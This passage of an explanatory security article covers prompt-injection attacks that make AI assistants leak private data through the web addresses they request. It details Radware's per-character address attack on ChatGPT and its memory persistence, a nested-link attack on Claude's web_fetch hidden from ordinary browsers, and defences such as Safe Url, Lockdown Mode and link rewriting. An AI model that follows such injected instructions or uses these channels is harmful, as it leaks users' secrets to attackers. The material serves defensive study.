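2. The user asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account. ChatGPT reads the attacker's email along with the others.
3. Following the email's instructions, ChatGPT finds the private data and opens the matching address for each character.
4. The attacker reads the characters from the server's log.

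For Dana's access code, the log would show requests for r, 7, 4, 4, 1 and 9, but none for the hyphen. No single request contains the whole code, and ChatGPT never changes an address.

To keep the characters in order, Radware also prepared a separate address for each character at each position. The letter "a" had ten, labelled a0 to a9. With 36 letters and digits, a ten-character text takes 360 addresses. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and says an improved version succeeded every time.

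The attack could also continue after the first conversation. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from using its memory after it used a connector in the same chat. It also stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses directly from memory. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. In Radware's demonstration, a shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to read and follow the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message.

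OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

### Addresses that are already public

In January 2026, OpenAI described its general rule for addresses that ChatGPT requests automatically:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
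2. Before ChatGPT opens a page or loads an image automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT can request it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells ChatGPT to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user then decides whether to open it.

Suppose Dana's assistant followed this rule and tried to open reports.example/faults/r7-4419. The crawler would probably never have seen that address, because the assistant had only just written it. The software would stop the automatic request without needing to recognise the access code, even if reports.example were a respected site.

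As Rehberger understands the rule, an address that the user types also counts as safe to open in that chat. This is reasonable when Dana chooses the address herself, but an attacker could persuade her to paste a harmful one.

A harmless address can fail the check too. The crawler may not have found a page published that morning, and a search on a shop's website may produce a results page that never existed before. The user then has to judge the warning, which has the same weakness as any other approval screen.

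OpenAI calls this protection Safe Url. According to OpenAI, it also covers bookmarks and page visits in its Atlas web browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI uses a similar approach for small applications that run inside ChatGPT. These run in a restricted environment that detects unexpected communications and asks the user to approve them.

OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents ChatGPT from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it requests. A page whose address passes the check may still contain false information or an injected instruction.

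The rule can also fail if the attacker uses addresses the crawler already knows. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this. Rehberger points out that a large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index. An attacker could assign each page a letter or digit and explain the code in the injected instruction.

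He also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the protection or use it. OpenAI's log viewer still loaded outside images in November 2025, almost two years after ChatGPT received its first check.

### Claude's web_fetch tool

Anthropic uses a different rule for web_fetch, Claude's tool for opening web pages. In Claude's chat product, the tool could open only the exact addresses that the user had entered or Claude's search tool had returned. An injected instruction therefore couldn't make Claude open a new address containing private data.

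But web_fetch could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to obtain information from Claude's memory of past conversations. Paul built a website and asked AI assistants visiting it to identify their user by finding the user's profile. To reach the profile, Claude had to choose a link for each letter of the user's name, and each page contained the links for the next letter.

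This worked, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. The site showed the instructions only to visitors whose user agent identified them as Claude, so a person checking the site in an ordinary browser would not have seen them.

Nested links have an advantage over ZombieAgent's list. Claude had to open one page before it could choose a link on the next, so the requests couldn't arrive in the wrong order. The site could also create new addresses at every step, letting Claude spell a name with repeated letters without visiting any page twice.

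dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, dates Paul's publication to 9 July 2026. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and didn't pay a bounty. It then stopped web_fetch from opening links that the tool had found on fetched pages. Claude can still open a page that its search tool returns, but it can no longer explore a site just by following links.

Even the stricter rule depends on where an application puts untrusted text. When Anthropic introduced web_fetch for developers in 2025, the tool accepted addresses from user messages and from the results of some other tools. Willison warned that developers often insert outside text into what the software treats as a user message. If Dana's assistant did this with the customer's document, the tool could treat a link in it as one Dana supplied. Developers can avoid this by limiting web_fetch to an allowlist of domains, which Willison considers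 a much stronger protection.

### How much fixed addresses can carry

If an attacker has N addresses and each is equally likely to be requested, one request carries log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, that is log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. Leaking a random password of 16 lowercase letters and digits would then take 16 requests.

This is slow compared with writing data directly into an address. An address with 2,000 usable characters can carry 12,000 bits, and sending the same amount with 36 fixed addresses would take about 2,300 requests. But an attacker who wants only one access code doesn't need to send that much data.

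Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same full address twice in a session. Alternatively, the software could store each page for a few minutes, so that a repeated visit wouldn't reach the attacker's server. Either measure would limit what 36 addresses can reveal:

| What the agent can do | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|
| Visit the addresses repeatedly, in an order the attacker can see | About 5.2 bits per request, with no fixed limit |
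| Visit all 36 once each, in an order the attacker can see | At most 138 bits |
| Visit any of the 36 once each, with the order lost | At most 36 bits |

The 138 bits come from the number of orders in which the agent can visit the 36 addresses. There are 36 choices for the first address, 35 for the second, and so on, which gives 36! orders, and log₂ 36! is about 138. If the agent can stop before visiting every address, the limit rises to about 139.5 bits.

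If the order is lost, the attacker learns only which of the 36 addresses the agent visited. Each is either visited or not, which gives 36 bits, still enough for a ten-digit phone number (about 33 bits). These limits exclude anything the agent might reveal through the delays between requests.

An ordinary spelling attack would carry much less than 138 bits. The attacker would lose one of the 4s in Dana's code, because the agent could visit the address for 4 only once. To use the full capacity, the model would have to convert the data into a particular order of all 36 addresses, which is much harder than spelling.

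However, a ban on repeated visits would not stop Radware's method, which uses a separate address for each character in each position. With 360 addresses, the agent could send any string of ten letters and digits, or about 52 bits, without using an address twice. It could visit the addresses in any order because each one identifies its character's position.

The attacker could also prepare an address for every possible secret. If Dana's company always uses "r7-" followed by four digits, there are only 10,000 possible codes. With a page in the index for each code, a single request would reveal the right one, so a ban on repeated visits wouldn't help.

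Limiting the number of requests to each site would slow down attacks that send data one character at a time. It wouldn't stop an attacker who can repeat the attack in many sessions or who needs only one request. One request can be enough because some valuable secrets are very small. For example, which of two pages the assistant fetches can reveal whether a company plans to accept a takeover offer.

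### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode removes this channel by limiting browsing to cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says that browsing then sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server never receives a request showing which page ChatGPT chose.

OpenAI introduced the setting in February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. In June it began offering the setting to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own ChatGPT Business accounts.

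Besides restricting browsing, images, agent mode and research, Lockdown Mode prevents ChatGPT from downloading files to analyse. It also prevents users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. Users can still upload files, generate images, use memory and share conversations. Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

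In Lockdown Mode, search results may be old or missing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. People who turn it on for a personal account can turn it off for one chat, which is convenient but removes the protection when they want to use a riskier feature.

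Lockdown Mode's limits on sending messages through a connector depend on the account. On personal and self-managed business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and actions that change them, such as sending a message, when these conflict with its protections. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT can still use connected data it has already synchronised.

In a workspace managed by an organisation, administrators choose which connectors remain available in Lockdown Mode and what each can do. If they let Dana's assistant post to Slack, it can still post there when the mode is on.

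OpenAI advises administrators to allow such actions only if they are confident that an attacker can't see the effects. An attacker may be able to see an effect of a post even in a private Slack channel, because the post can trigger a link preview request. Administrators who follow this advice therefore need to know how the chat platform handles links.

### Why a chat post needs a separate check

OpenAI's rule about public addresses applies when ChatGPT requests a page. When an assistant posts a link in Slack, Slack's server makes the request, so a similar check on the assistant's own requests would not cover that link.

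The same is true of Teams and Telegram. Their fetchers don't consult the assistant's allowlist or OpenAI's index before they contact a website.

Software therefore has to check the text before the assistant posts it. Some products already check links in answers, but their documentation doesn't show that they check everything an assistant sends to a chat platform.

| Product | What happens to an untrusted address | Where the check applies | Posts to Slack or Teams |
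|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | The software replaces it | Chat in Salesforce's web application | Not covered by this check |
| Glean | The software records it or replaces it | Answers from Glean's assistant and selected agents | Not established |
| ChatGPT | The software blocks the request or asks the user | Requests that ChatGPT makes | Not established |

Agentforce replaces any address that isn't on its Trusted URLs list with a fixed placeholder. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that this also covers addresses in page code, including those for images, embedded pages and backgrounds. The browser therefore can't request the original address, and the user can't click on it.

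PromptArmor says this finding applies only to Agentforce's chat in the Salesforce web application. An agent that sends data with a tool needs another safeguard, such as human approval. PromptArmor also advises administrators not to trust a whole group of sites if outsiders can publish on any of them.

Replacing links can interrupt ordinary work. Agentforce Coworker, a Salesforce product in beta, removes addresses by default. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* says administrators must add outside data sources, such as Google Docs, as trusted URLs before they can finish importing data from them. But trusting all of Google Docs would also allow links to documents an attacker had created there.

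Glean, which makes an AI assistant for searching company data, gives administrators more choices. According to Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring*, the software can keep a link if the user provided it, a trusted tool returned it, or it leads to a trusted domain. Administrators decide whether the software only records other links or also removes those it rates as medium risk or higher. Only recording a link would not prevent a leak through a chat post, because the chat platform could fetch the link before anyone read the record.

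Administrators can also decide how closely a link must match one from a trusted tool. If the full address must match, a link fails the check when the model has added data to it. If only the domain must match, the model can add Dana's code to an address on that domain and the link will still pass.

Glean makes some exceptions that administrators can't turn off. If a user pastes a link, Glean also accepts other addresses on the same domain. If Dana pasted a link to a document on the customer's website, an injected instruction could make the assistant write another address on that site with the code in it, and Glean's check would accept it.

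Glean also always accepts domains reserved for examples and tests, such as those ending in .example. An assessor who tested the check with one would see the link remain and might wrongly conclude that the check was broken. The test requires an ordinary domain that the company hasn't approved.

A developer could build a stricter check into Dana's Slack connector:

1. Find every web address in the finished message, including image addresses and those in less common link notations.
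2. Keep an address only if it exactly matches one that Dana typed or that a trusted tool returned. A link from the customer's document would not qualify, even if the document reader is a trusted tool.
3. Replace every other address with a placeholder. Leaving the address as plain text isn't enough, because Slack could still recognise it as a link.
4. Post the message with link previews turned off, in case the check missed an address.
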